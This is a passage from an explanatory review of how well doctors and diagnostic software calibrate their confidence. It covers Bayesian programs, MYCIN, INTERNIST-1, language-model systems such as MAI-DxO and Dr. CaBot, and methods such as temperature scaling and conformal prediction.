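| After a positive result | 95% | 46–65% | 70% | 2–11% |
| After a negative result | 50% | 10–19% | 5% | 0.43–2.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, positive result | 4.8 | 2.6 | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Likelihood ratio, negative result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |

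Morgan and colleagues divided each participant's post-test odds by their pre-test odds to get the likelihood ratio that the participant had in effect applied but not stated.

For pneumonia, nearly all the error came from the participants' starting estimate, which was too high. Someone who starts at 80% and correctly applies a likelihood ratio of 2.6 arrives at 91%, close to the participants' 95% and far above the correct range. For ischaemia, the starting estimate was also too high, but the participants made a larger error when they updated it. Starting from 10%, even a likelihood ratio of 2.7 would give only 23%, and the participants said 70%.

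Morgan and colleagues found that participants' pre-test estimates were too high in all four scenarios, while how well they updated those estimates varied with the test. They updated reasonably well for chest X-rays and urine cultures, though people who start at 80% have little room to raise their estimate too far. The typical participant gave the same probability of breast cancer after a negative mammogram as before it, although a negative result should cut the odds to a quarter or less.

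The participants also answered a purely numerical question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who aren't.

These estimates could affect treatment. After a positive stress test, 78% of participants would have treated the woman for ischaemia, although her chance of having it was at most 11% based on the evidence. After a negative X-ray, 73% would still have given the smoker antibiotics. But the figures may not reflect how participants usually make these decisions. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and the US health research agency AHRQ notes that medical students may learn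 about test accuracy but get little training in using probabilities with patients. Many participants also worked in academic hospitals, where serious disease is more common than in primary care, and this may have raised their estimates.

### Why doctors seldom learn how a case ended

Ashley Meyer, who led the 2013 study, told CRICO that weather forecasters become well calibrated because they get constant feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know by the end of that day whether it rained, but doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right.

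Doctors may not hear about a wrong diagnosis because the patient has gone elsewhere. Another reason, according to KevinMD's *How should physicians hear back about their diagnostic errors* (2019), is that telling a doctor about an error can be uncomfortable, because it calls the doctor's thinking into question. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) write in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* that people often interpret a lack of feedback as good news. A doctor who hears nothing about 50 patients may conclude that all 50 diagnoses were right.

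Hospital physicians interviewed for *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* said they checked patients' records later to see how the cases had turned out. One explained that the admission notes may not contain the correct diagnosis, because the doctor may not work it out until the second or third day, and the record doesn't show when that happened. Sometimes the correct diagnosis never becomes clear.

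Aiyer and colleagues found mixed results on whether experienced doctors are better calibrated than beginners. Several studies showed no improvement with experience, although experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising a complicated case and lowering their confidence. If ordinary practice taught calibration, experienced doctors should be clearly better calibrated.

### Trials of feedback and reflection

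Kuhn and colleagues tested whether feedback would bring doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. They randomly assigned 69 first-year residents in Dutch general practice to diagnose 12 written cases with or without feedback. Everyone gave one diagnosis per case and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. After each case, the 34 residents in the feedback group saw the correct diagnosis beside their own.

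The groups with and without feedback were both right a little over 40% of the time. The researchers measured overconfidence by converting confidence ratings to 0, 0.5 or 1 and subtracting the accuracy score for each diagnosis. Overconfidence averaged 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without it, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.176). The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, counting overconfidence and underconfidence alike, was slightly larger with feedback (0.46 compared with 0.42), which could also be chance (*p* = 0.204).

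A further analysis suggests why feedback didn't help. On cases they diagnosed correctly, residents who received feedback were underconfident by 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the others. On cases they got wrong, the two groups were almost equally overconfident. Seeing their mistakes may have made the residents more cautious in general without helping them recognise which diagnoses were doubtful. The researchers added this analysis after the main results, so it is weaker evidence. An earlier trial by Nederhand and colleagues found that feedback improved calibration, but its cases were easy, and doctors who are nearly always right can become well calibrated by giving a high rating every time.

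Staal and colleagues got a more encouraging result with chest X-rays. They randomised 125 Dutch medical interns, mostly beginners, into three groups. On the first 20 X-rays, one group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All three then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. The researchers measured calibration with R², here the share of the variation in interns' confidence that goes with variation in their accuracy. R² was 0.05 in the group that had received no feedback, 0.12 in the group told right or wrong, and 0.19 in the group given explanations.

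This measure shows whether the more accurate interns were also the more confident ones, so it could be high even if every intern were overconfident by 30 points. The averages are easier to interpret. Interns without feedback were right 49% of the time, and their average confidence was 5.7 out of 10. Those who got explanations were right 68% of the time, and their average confidence was 6.4. The overconfidence disappeared mainly because the interns got better at reading X-rays, and Staal and colleagues accept that they may not have got any better at judging themselves. Feedback made no difference to calibration on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two.

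Another approach is to make people question their first answer. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 12 photographs of skin conditions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and a confidence rating. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the features for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives. The other group spent the time looking for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

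| | Reflection (33 students) | Puzzle (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Final confidence | 64.3% | 58.9% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 15 | 20 |

Students who reflected ended up significantly more accurate, but the groups did not differ significantly in confidence or calibration. The 11-point advantage overstates the benefit of reflection because the reflection group was already ahead before it reflected. Its accuracy rose by about 4 points, while the other group's fell by 2. The researchers assigned whole groups of students by hospital placement instead of randomising individuals, so the groups may have differed from the start. Students' guesses at how many of the 12 they had got right did not correlate significantly with their actual scores in either group.

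Some medical schools now ask students how sure they are of each answer and give confident wrong answers the lowest mark, according to *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons Can Bias Medical Decision Making* (Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues, 2020). This gives students a reason to admit doubt. The feedback trials were much shorter, with feedback on at most 20 cases in a single experiment, so they provide little evidence about what years of regular feedback might achieve.

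### Written cases and real patients

Most of this evidence comes from small sets of cases that researchers wrote or selected, often because they were difficult, and that choice can make well-calibrated doctors look overconfident. Suppose 100 patients have the same findings, but 80 have one disease and 20 have another. A doctor who diagnoses the first disease in all 100 with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a researcher who wants a difficult case may pick one of the 20, and then every doctor who reasons this way will be 80% confident and wrong.

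The two hard cases in Meyer's study may have been of this kind, since almost everybody got them wrong. Costa Filho and colleagues defined their difficult photographs as the six on which the students did worst, so some overconfidence on them was almost inevitable. Such results show that people often fail to notice when a case is unusual, but not how often confident diagnoses are wrong in an ordinary clinic.

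In 24 of the 77 studies Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, participants could list several diagnoses. If an answer counts as correct whenever the true disease is on the list, people who write longer lists will look more accurate. More than half the studies had fewer than 100 participants. Clinicians may also behave differently with patients than with written cases. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than with a written case.

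Studies of real patients avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, but the correct diagnosis is harder to establish. Cucchetti and colleagues cite one in which only about 15% of the patients given a 90% chance of pneumonia had it. *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (Podbregar, Voga and Krivec, 2001) compared diagnoses with autopsy findings for 126 patients who had died in an intensive care unit. Among patients whose diagnosis had been considered completely certain, 8.7% had a missed diagnosis that would probably have changed the treatment and the outcome. The figure was 10.0% for those with minor uncertainty and 10.5% for those with major uncertainty. These errors were almost as common when doctors were certain as when they were not, but there were only 12 in all, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

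## How a system produces a ranked list of diagnoses

Computer programs have produced differential diagnoses since the 1960s, using different methods. Some calculate a probability for each disease from the records of past patients. Others apply rules or add up points that experts have assigned to findings. Language models write the list as text. A disease's rank may therefore reflect a calculated probability, a points total, or just the order in which a model wrote the names.

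### Bayesian programs

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, developed the best-known early program, which was for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a form, such as where the pain was and whether the abdomen was rigid. The computer held a table of how often each finding had occurred in each of seven conditions among 600 earlier patients. The conditions included appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain, which goes away without anyone finding the cause.

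The program applied Bayes' rule to all the conditions at once. It multiplied the pre-test probability of each condition by the frequency of the finding in that condition, then divided by the sum of all the products so that the results added up to 100%:

$$P(D_i \mid F) = \frac{P(D_i)\,P(F \mid D_i)}{\sum_j P(D_j)\,P(F \mid D_j)}$$

Here $D_i$ is one of the conditions and $F$ is the finding. An invented example has three conditions and a patient with a rigid abdomen.

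| Condition | Pre-test probability | How often the abdomen is rigid | Product | Post-test probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perforated ulcer | 10% | 70% | 0.07 | 32% |
| Appendicitis | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 41% |
| Non-specific pain | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 27% |

The products add up to 0.22, and dividing each by that total gives 41% for appendicitis, 32% for an ulcer (0.07 divided by 0.22) and 27% for non-specific pain, which has dropped from first place to last. A rigid abdomen points most strongly to an ulcer, but an ulcer was so unlikely to begin with that appendicitis still ranks above it. For the next finding, the program repeats the calculation starting from these percentages.

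This repetition is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same condition. Programmers assumed independence because 30 yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a billion combinations, and nobody has enough patients to measure how common each combination is. If the findings are independent, 30 frequencies per condition are enough.

Suppose the doctor also ticks "guarding", a tensing of the abdominal muscles when someone presses on them, and that every patient with a rigid abdomen has guarding and nobody else does. The tick adds no information, so the list should not change, but the program multiplies by 70%, 30% and 10% again.

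| Condition | Sign counted once | Counted twice | Counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perforated ulcer | 32% | 60% | 80% |
| Appendicitis | 41% | 33% | 19% |
| Non-specific pain | 27% | 7% | 1% |

One sign alone moves the ulcer into first place and then up to 80%. Real findings rarely overlap completely, but partial overlap, as with the four Centor signs, causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the overlapping signs point to the right disease, the top diagnosis may still be correct even though its percentage is too high.

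The Leeds program did well despite this. *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (de Dombal et al., 1972) reports that it was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. In a related trial with 472 patients, the program used estimates by six clinicians instead of frequencies from real patients and lost its advantage over doctors, so good data mattered more to its accuracy than perfect independence.

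However, the program and its data never worked as well in other places as they had in Leeds, even after researchers adjusted the pre-test probabilities. One likely reason is that doctors elsewhere used words like "rigid" differently. The program also treated each patient as having exactly one of the conditions in its table, so a woman whose pain came from a disease outside the table would still get a list of percentages that added up to 100%.

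Later Bayesian programs handled overlapping findings by recording which ones depended on each other. Some could also choose the next test, which Gorry and Barnett had explored by 1968. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that these programs reached expert level in fields such as pathology, but that few people adopted them because experts had to supply so much detailed data on how findings relate to diseases.

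### MYCIN's certainty factors

Researchers at Stanford tried to manage without those data in the 1970s. Their program, MYCIN, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It contained several hundred if-then rules that the researchers wrote with specialists. One rule was that if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a purple stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

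The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), with 0 for no evidence either way. MYCIN started from a question, searched for rules that could answer it and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required. If a fact was uncertain, the conclusion became weaker. For example, if the doctor was 0.8 certain that the organism grew in chains, and sure of the rest, the rule contributed 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

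When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainty factors with this formula:

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2\,(1 - CF_1)$$

Two rules with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. Each new piece of support closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and the order of the rules makes no difference. MYCIN at first handled conflicting evidence by subtraction, so one contrary rule of 0.8 could reduce a near-certain 0.999 to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that the program required before it would use a conclusion. The developers later changed the formula for conflicting evidence to

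$$CF = \frac{CF_1 + CF_2}{1 - \min(|CF_1|,\,|CF_2|)}$$

which gives 0.995 for the same pair.

Certainty factors look like probabilities, but the factors for all the candidates need not add up to 1. An expert who gives a rule a strength of 0.7 for streptococcus is not claiming a 30% chance that the organism is something else. Shortliffe and Buchanan, who devised the system, wanted it that way because the specialists they worked with did not regard evidence for a conclusion as partial evidence against it.

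The more serious difference is that a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes a belief. For evidence in favour, Shortliffe and Buchanan defined it as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

$$CF = \frac{P(\text{disease} \mid \text{evidence}) - P(\text{disease})}{1 - P(\text{disease})}$$

Adams showed in *A Probability Model of Medical Reasoning and the MYCIN Model* (1976) that ranking diseases by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first disease gets a certainty factor of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the second ranks higher even though it is less likely.

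Heckerman (1986) found an interpretation of certainty factors that makes the combining formula consistent with probability theory. If a positive certainty factor stands for 1 − 1/*LR*, where *LR* is a likelihood ratio, then combining factors is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios. For example, factors of 0.7 and 0.4 correspond to ratios of 3.33 and 1.67. The product of these ratios is 5.56, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.82. Under this interpretation, MYCIN combined evidence much as de Dombal's program did, and also counted overlapping evidence twice, but it left out the pre-test probability.

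MYCIN still gave good advice within its narrow field. In a study by Yu and colleagues (1979), eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's faculty. However, the study tested treatments, and one treatment can cover several organisms, so ranking the organisms in slightly the wrong order may do no harm. MYCIN could also show the rules behind its advice, which influenced later work on explanation, but no hospital used it routinely.

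### INTERNIST-1 and its successors

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was built to cover nearly all of internal medicine, with about 500 diseases and 3,500 findings. It ranked diseases by points. For every link between a finding and a disease, experts scored how strongly the finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. They also scored how much each finding needs explaining, since a mild headache may not need an explanation but a massive bleed does.

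A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings it could explain. It lost points for findings it usually causes but the patient didn't have, and for findings it couldn't explain. The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors and asked questions to separate them. It made a diagnosis only when the leader was at least 80 points ahead, the value of a finding that practically proves a disease. It then set aside the findings this disease explained and repeated the process on the rest, so unlike de Dombal's program it could diagnose several diseases in one patient.

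Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes case conferences in which an expert called the discussant is given the record of a difficult case without the outcome and reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. The 19 patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 missed 18 of these, the hospital doctors who had treated the patients missed 15, and the discussants missed 8. The program could not reason about anatomy or about the order in which symptoms appeared, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause.

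Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, used the same store of knowledge but was a reference tool that left the diagnosis to the doctor. Berner and colleagues (1994) tested it and three other commercial programs on 105 difficult cases. Depending on the program, the list included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. To find them, a doctor had to enter the findings in the program's own vocabulary and then read through many poor suggestions.

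### Lists written by language models

A doctor can paste a patient's notes into a language model and ask for the five most likely diagnoses. The model needs neither a table of frequencies nor a fixed vocabulary. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the list is finished.

The model assigns probabilities to words. It doesn't have to work out the chance of each disease and sort the results, so the first disease on the list may simply be the one that fit most naturally there in the text. The order is still informative, because medical writing often names the most likely disease first and a model can learn this from its training. But doctors also write lists that start with the most dangerous disease. If a model adds "60%" after a diagnosis, it has generated that figure as text too, but that alone doesn't tell us whether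 the figure is right.

Omissions from a language model's list are also harder to interpret. De Dombal's program gave every condition in its table a percentage, so a doctor could see that an ulcer had been included in the calculation and came out as unlikely. If an ulcer is missing from a language model's list, the doctor can't tell whether there was a good reason to leave it out.

### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

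The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) gives a language model some of the older programs' structure. Most tests of medical AI provide all the findings at once, but MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to obtain the rest. One example begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. After scans, a biopsy and questions about her history, the likely diagnosis is cancer.

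The 2025 paper by Nori and colleagues, an earlier version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026, describes how the system works. A single language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, gives each a probability and revises the figures after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
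- Dr. Challenger argues against the current favourite, points out findings that contradict it and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would provide the same information and rejects expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel agrees to ask the patient questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. It may commit only if its certainty is above a set threshold. Otherwise it collects more information and begins another round. An optional step estimates the cost of the tests and lets the panel cancel them.

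A test is worth choosing if its result would help distinguish between the leading diagnoses. In the invented abdominal case, these were appendicitis at 41% and a perforated ulcer at 32%. A blood test that is abnormal in 80% of patients with either disease would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose instead that an X-ray shows escaped air in 75% of patients with a perforated ulcer and 1% of other patients. Air on the X-ray would raise the probability of an ulcer to about 97%, and its absence would lower it to about 11%.

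Dr. Hypothesis is instructed to update its probabilities in this Bayesian way, but a language model estimates them without a table of measured frequencies. The rule for committing also depends on these estimates, so an overconfident model would stop collecting information too soon. INTERNIST-1 had a different safeguard, which was to require a large lead over the competing diseases.

Nori and colleagues describe a case in which the panel structure seems to have helped. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests at an estimated cost of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The system asked about hand sanitiser, the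 patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it can't show how often the panel helps this much.

#### Results

The *Science* study used 304 very hard cases from the *NEJM* conferences and a separate set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses.

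| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors with reference materials | Generalist doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard *NEJM* cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The system's work-ups also cost less than the doctors', according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

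Most of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors came from the underlying language model. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports how several models did with a short, simple instruction and as part of MAI-DxO.

| Model | Cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Very hard | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Very hard | 72% | almost 87% |
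| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Very hard | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

GPT-5 alone was 43 points ahead of doctors with reference materials on the very hard cases, and the panel added about four more. The panel also cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from roughly $8,400. It helped weaker models much more, but made little difference on emergency cases. Explicit hypotheses and a devil's advocate may matter most when the first plausible diagnosis is likely to be wrong, as it often is in cases a journal chose for their difficulty.

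#### What the simulation leaves out

No patient took part in the study. In the version Nori and colleagues describe, a language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case record and revealed findings only when the system or a doctor requested them. If a requested test result wasn't in the record, the Gatekeeper generated a realistic one. Physicians checked 508 of its answers and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Because the Gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis, its invented results may still have fitted the disease more closely than real ones would.

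In the simulation, the doctors typed their questions into a chat window and got answers in clinical language. They could not see the patient or rely on years of knowing them, so they lacked much of the information their intuition depends on. They were also generalists working alone, while in practice specialists or teams handle cases like these.

The *NEJM* cases included nobody who was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone without one. This rate is especially important in general practice, where most patients with a worrying symptom turn out to be fine. Some of the published cases might also have been in the models' training data, although in the earlier version the system did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the training data ended.

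Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will receive their usual care and also talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with the doctors'.

### Dr. CaBot and the expert discussants

The *NEJM* asks a discussant to solve each of its cases, so discussants are a fairer comparison than the generalists in Microsoft's study. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a system called Dr. CaBot. The system receives the case as the discussant would and writes a full argument for its differential diagnosis, with references.

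Dr. CaBot first retrieves two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000 to use as examples of expert reasoning. A language model then searches 1.6 million medical journal abstracts up to 25 times, retrieving five articles each time, and uses the articles to write its discussion.

Five internal medicine physicians read pairs of discussions of 31 cases, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the original discussant, without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the source of 16 of the 62 texts (26%). Guessing would have got about half right, so they tended to mistake each kind of text for the other. One praised the "human speech patterns" in a discussion that Dr. CaBot had written. The physicians also rated the texts for 22 of the cases, still without knowing their source, and gave Dr. CaBot higher marks for overall quality, the justification of each diagnosis, the citations and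 how engaging the text was for learners.

These ratings show that doctors find the system's arguments convincing. They are weaker evidence that its list is better, because doctors can also give high ratings to a well-written argument for the wrong disease. The researchers therefore tried Dr. CaBot on 72 patients whose doctors had referred them to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. Using only the referral letters, Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%).

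That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 26 of the 72 patients ever received a diagnosis through the network's evaluation. Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in half of those. For the other 46, a match meant only that it agreed with the network's best hypothesis, which could be wrong. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis as a possibility. In 26 cases where the letter did not, Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%). Still, eight good leads among patients whom other doctors had been unable to diagnose could be valuable if the false leads are easy to check.

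### Settling on one answer too early

The *NEJM* cases contain a great deal of information by the time a discussant sees them, but a doctor needs the list most at the beginning, when there is little evidence and several diseases are still possible. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao et al., 2026) examined how language models handle different stages of a case. According to M3 Global Research, the study found that the models settle on one diagnosis too early when the evidence is uncertain.

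An earlier study by Rao and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. On 36 published cases, it scored 77% on questions about the final diagnosis but only 60% on questions about the initial differential. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since the final question comes after the test results. But a list made with little information should stay broad, and the models' lists are too narrow. Nori and colleagues noticed the same problem when they read cases on which o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed. Without the panel, o3 seemed to stick to its first diagnosis, much like a doctor who stops considering alternatives too soon.

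This may be partly because language models generate each word from the text so far. Once a model has named a disease, an argument for that disease is a natural continuation. Dr. Challenger is an attempt to counter this by making the model also write the argument against it.

Other results from 2026 are more favourable to language models when information is limited. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

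This doesn't contradict Rao and colleagues, because a model can find the right disease more often than doctors do and still drop the alternatives too soon. In the third of cases where the model's answer was wrong, a doctor who has a list of four other possibilities may be more likely to order the right test than one who has only a single confident answer.

To measure how much the stage of a case matters, Buckley and colleagues divided 377 *NEJM* cases into successive events, such as a new symptom or test result, and asked o3 for a list of diagnoses after each one. After the first event, the correct disease was on the list in only 27% of cases. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. But when the correct disease was on the list, its average position improved by only 0.3 places between the first event and the last. The extra information mainly led o3 to add diseases it had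 missed. A doctor looking at the first list could not have known that they were missing.

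## Where a system's confidence figure comes from and how accurate it is

The doctor could have taken a low confidence figure as a warning that the first list was probably missing the true disease, provided the figure was accurate. Systems produce confidence figures in four main ways, each measuring something different, so 80% from one system may not mean the same as 80% from another.

### Four ways to produce a figure

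A classifier is a program that chooses among a fixed set of diagnoses. It calculates a raw score for each one, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for diagnosis *i*. Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become 84%, 11% and 4%. Training adjusts the scores to give high percentages to the diseases that past patients turned out to have. Each percentage therefore estimates how common that disease was among similar patients in the training data. This makes it the closest of the four figures to a post-test probability. The estimate can still be poor. Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

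A language model will also give a figure if someone asks how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The model generates this stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer.

Token probability is how likely the model was to continue the text with a given token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model calculates these probabilities before it picks each token, and developers can read them off for the tokens in its answer.

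Repeated sampling uses the randomness in how a model picks its words. Researchers ask the same question several times, for example 20, and count the answers. If 14 of them are pneumonia, the agreement is 70%. Agreement measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%.

### Why the probability of a word is not the probability of a disease

Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack in 90% of its answers, writing "myocardial infarction" in 50% and "heart attack" in 40%. The probability of either term is much lower than the 90% probability of the diagnosis. Some repeated-sampling methods avoid this problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing before counting them.

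Long names can cause the opposite error. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first, "Ant", had a low probability. But once the model had written it, there was hardly any other way to finish the word, so the later tokens had very high probabilities. The average over all five was 75%, which looks like reasonable confidence.

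A model's probabilities also depend on how often diseases appear in its training text. If a patient's only symptom is a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, so a model asked repeatedly should vary its answers. Ren and colleagues point out that a model may instead answer "flu" almost every time because flu is so common in the training data. The high agreement would then be weak evidence of what the patient has.

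Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, tested confidence figures on the records of 660 patients at a large American hospital. Physicians had established from the charts that 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model whether the patient had each disease and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers "yes" and "no". They also asked each model to state a percentage.

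Neither figure separated sick patients from the rest. The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probability and 0.509 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance. The token probabilities were between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient. Their expected calibration error (ECE) for sepsis was only 0.07 because they happened to be close to the share of patients who had it, 43%. For heart failure, which was much rarer, their ECE was at least 0.21, and stated confidence had an ECE of 0.59 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

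An ordinary classifier trained on the same patients' data had errors of 0.02 to 0.10. Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the numbers inside the language models, and it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it almost as well as the classifier trained on the raw data. The language models therefore held useful information about the patients that did not show up in their answers. Much stronger models have since replaced both language models, so the size of these errors may not apply to current systems.

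Token probability can still help to rank diagnoses. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, took lists of diagnoses that older models had written for 392 published cases. They then used a separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to calculate the perplexity of each diagnosis as a continuation of the case description. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability per token, so a lower value means a more predictable diagnosis. The median was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for incorrect ones, or token probabilities of about 2.3% and 0.8%.

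The 2.3% figure is not a realistic probability that a correct diagnosis is correct, but the difference in scores between correct and incorrect diagnoses carries some information (AUROC 0.67). In about nine out of ten lists that contained the correct diagnosis, it scored better than the average incorrect one. But it did not reliably score better than the best-scoring incorrect diagnosis, which is necessary for the method to rank the right disease first.

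### Repairing the figures

Developers can often improve a confidence figure without retraining the model if they have held-out cases, which are cases with known diagnoses that they did not use to train the model.

#### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is to divide all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number, called the temperature, before converting them into percentages.

| Diagnosis | Raw score | Percentage | Score divided by 2 | New percentage |
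|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 84% | 1.5 | 63% |
| B | 1 | 11% | 0.5 | 23% |
| C | 0 | 4% | 0 | 14% |

A temperature above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers try different values on the held-out cases and keep the one that gives the confirmed diagnoses the highest probabilities overall. The temperature doesn't change the order of the diagnoses, so the top diagnosis is right as often as before.

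Temperature scaling sets only one number, so a few hundred cases may be enough to choose it. But one number can't correct errors that go in opposite directions. If a system is overconfident about chest pain and underconfident about rashes, a higher temperature will lower its confidence in both, which will make its figures more accurate for chest pain and less accurate for rashes.

Developers can correct stated confidence in a similar way, by replacing each figure with the share of answers at that confidence level that were right. If a model gives 90% for nearly every answer and is right 70% of the time, the corrected figure will be 70% for nearly every answer. The corrected figures are well calibrated but barely discriminate between right and wrong answers.

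#### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to replace the single figure with a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of cases. The method for building it is called conformal prediction. With a classifier and 99 held-out cases, it works like this:

1. For each held-out case, look up the percentage that the classifier gave to the disease the patient actually had.
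2. Sort the 99 percentages from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 15%.
3. For a new patient, list every disease to which the classifier gives at least 15%.

A patient with percentages of 84%, 11% and 4% would get a list of one disease, while a patient with 63%, 23% and 14% would get a list of two. A longer list means the classifier is less certain.

The 90% rate follows from a simple argument. Add the new patient to the 99 old ones and rank all 100 by the percentage the classifier gave to their true disease. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, every place in the ranking is equally likely. The chance of being in the top 90 is 90%, and in all those cases the true disease is on the list. In general, for an accepted miss rate of α,

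$$P(\text{true disease is in the set}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

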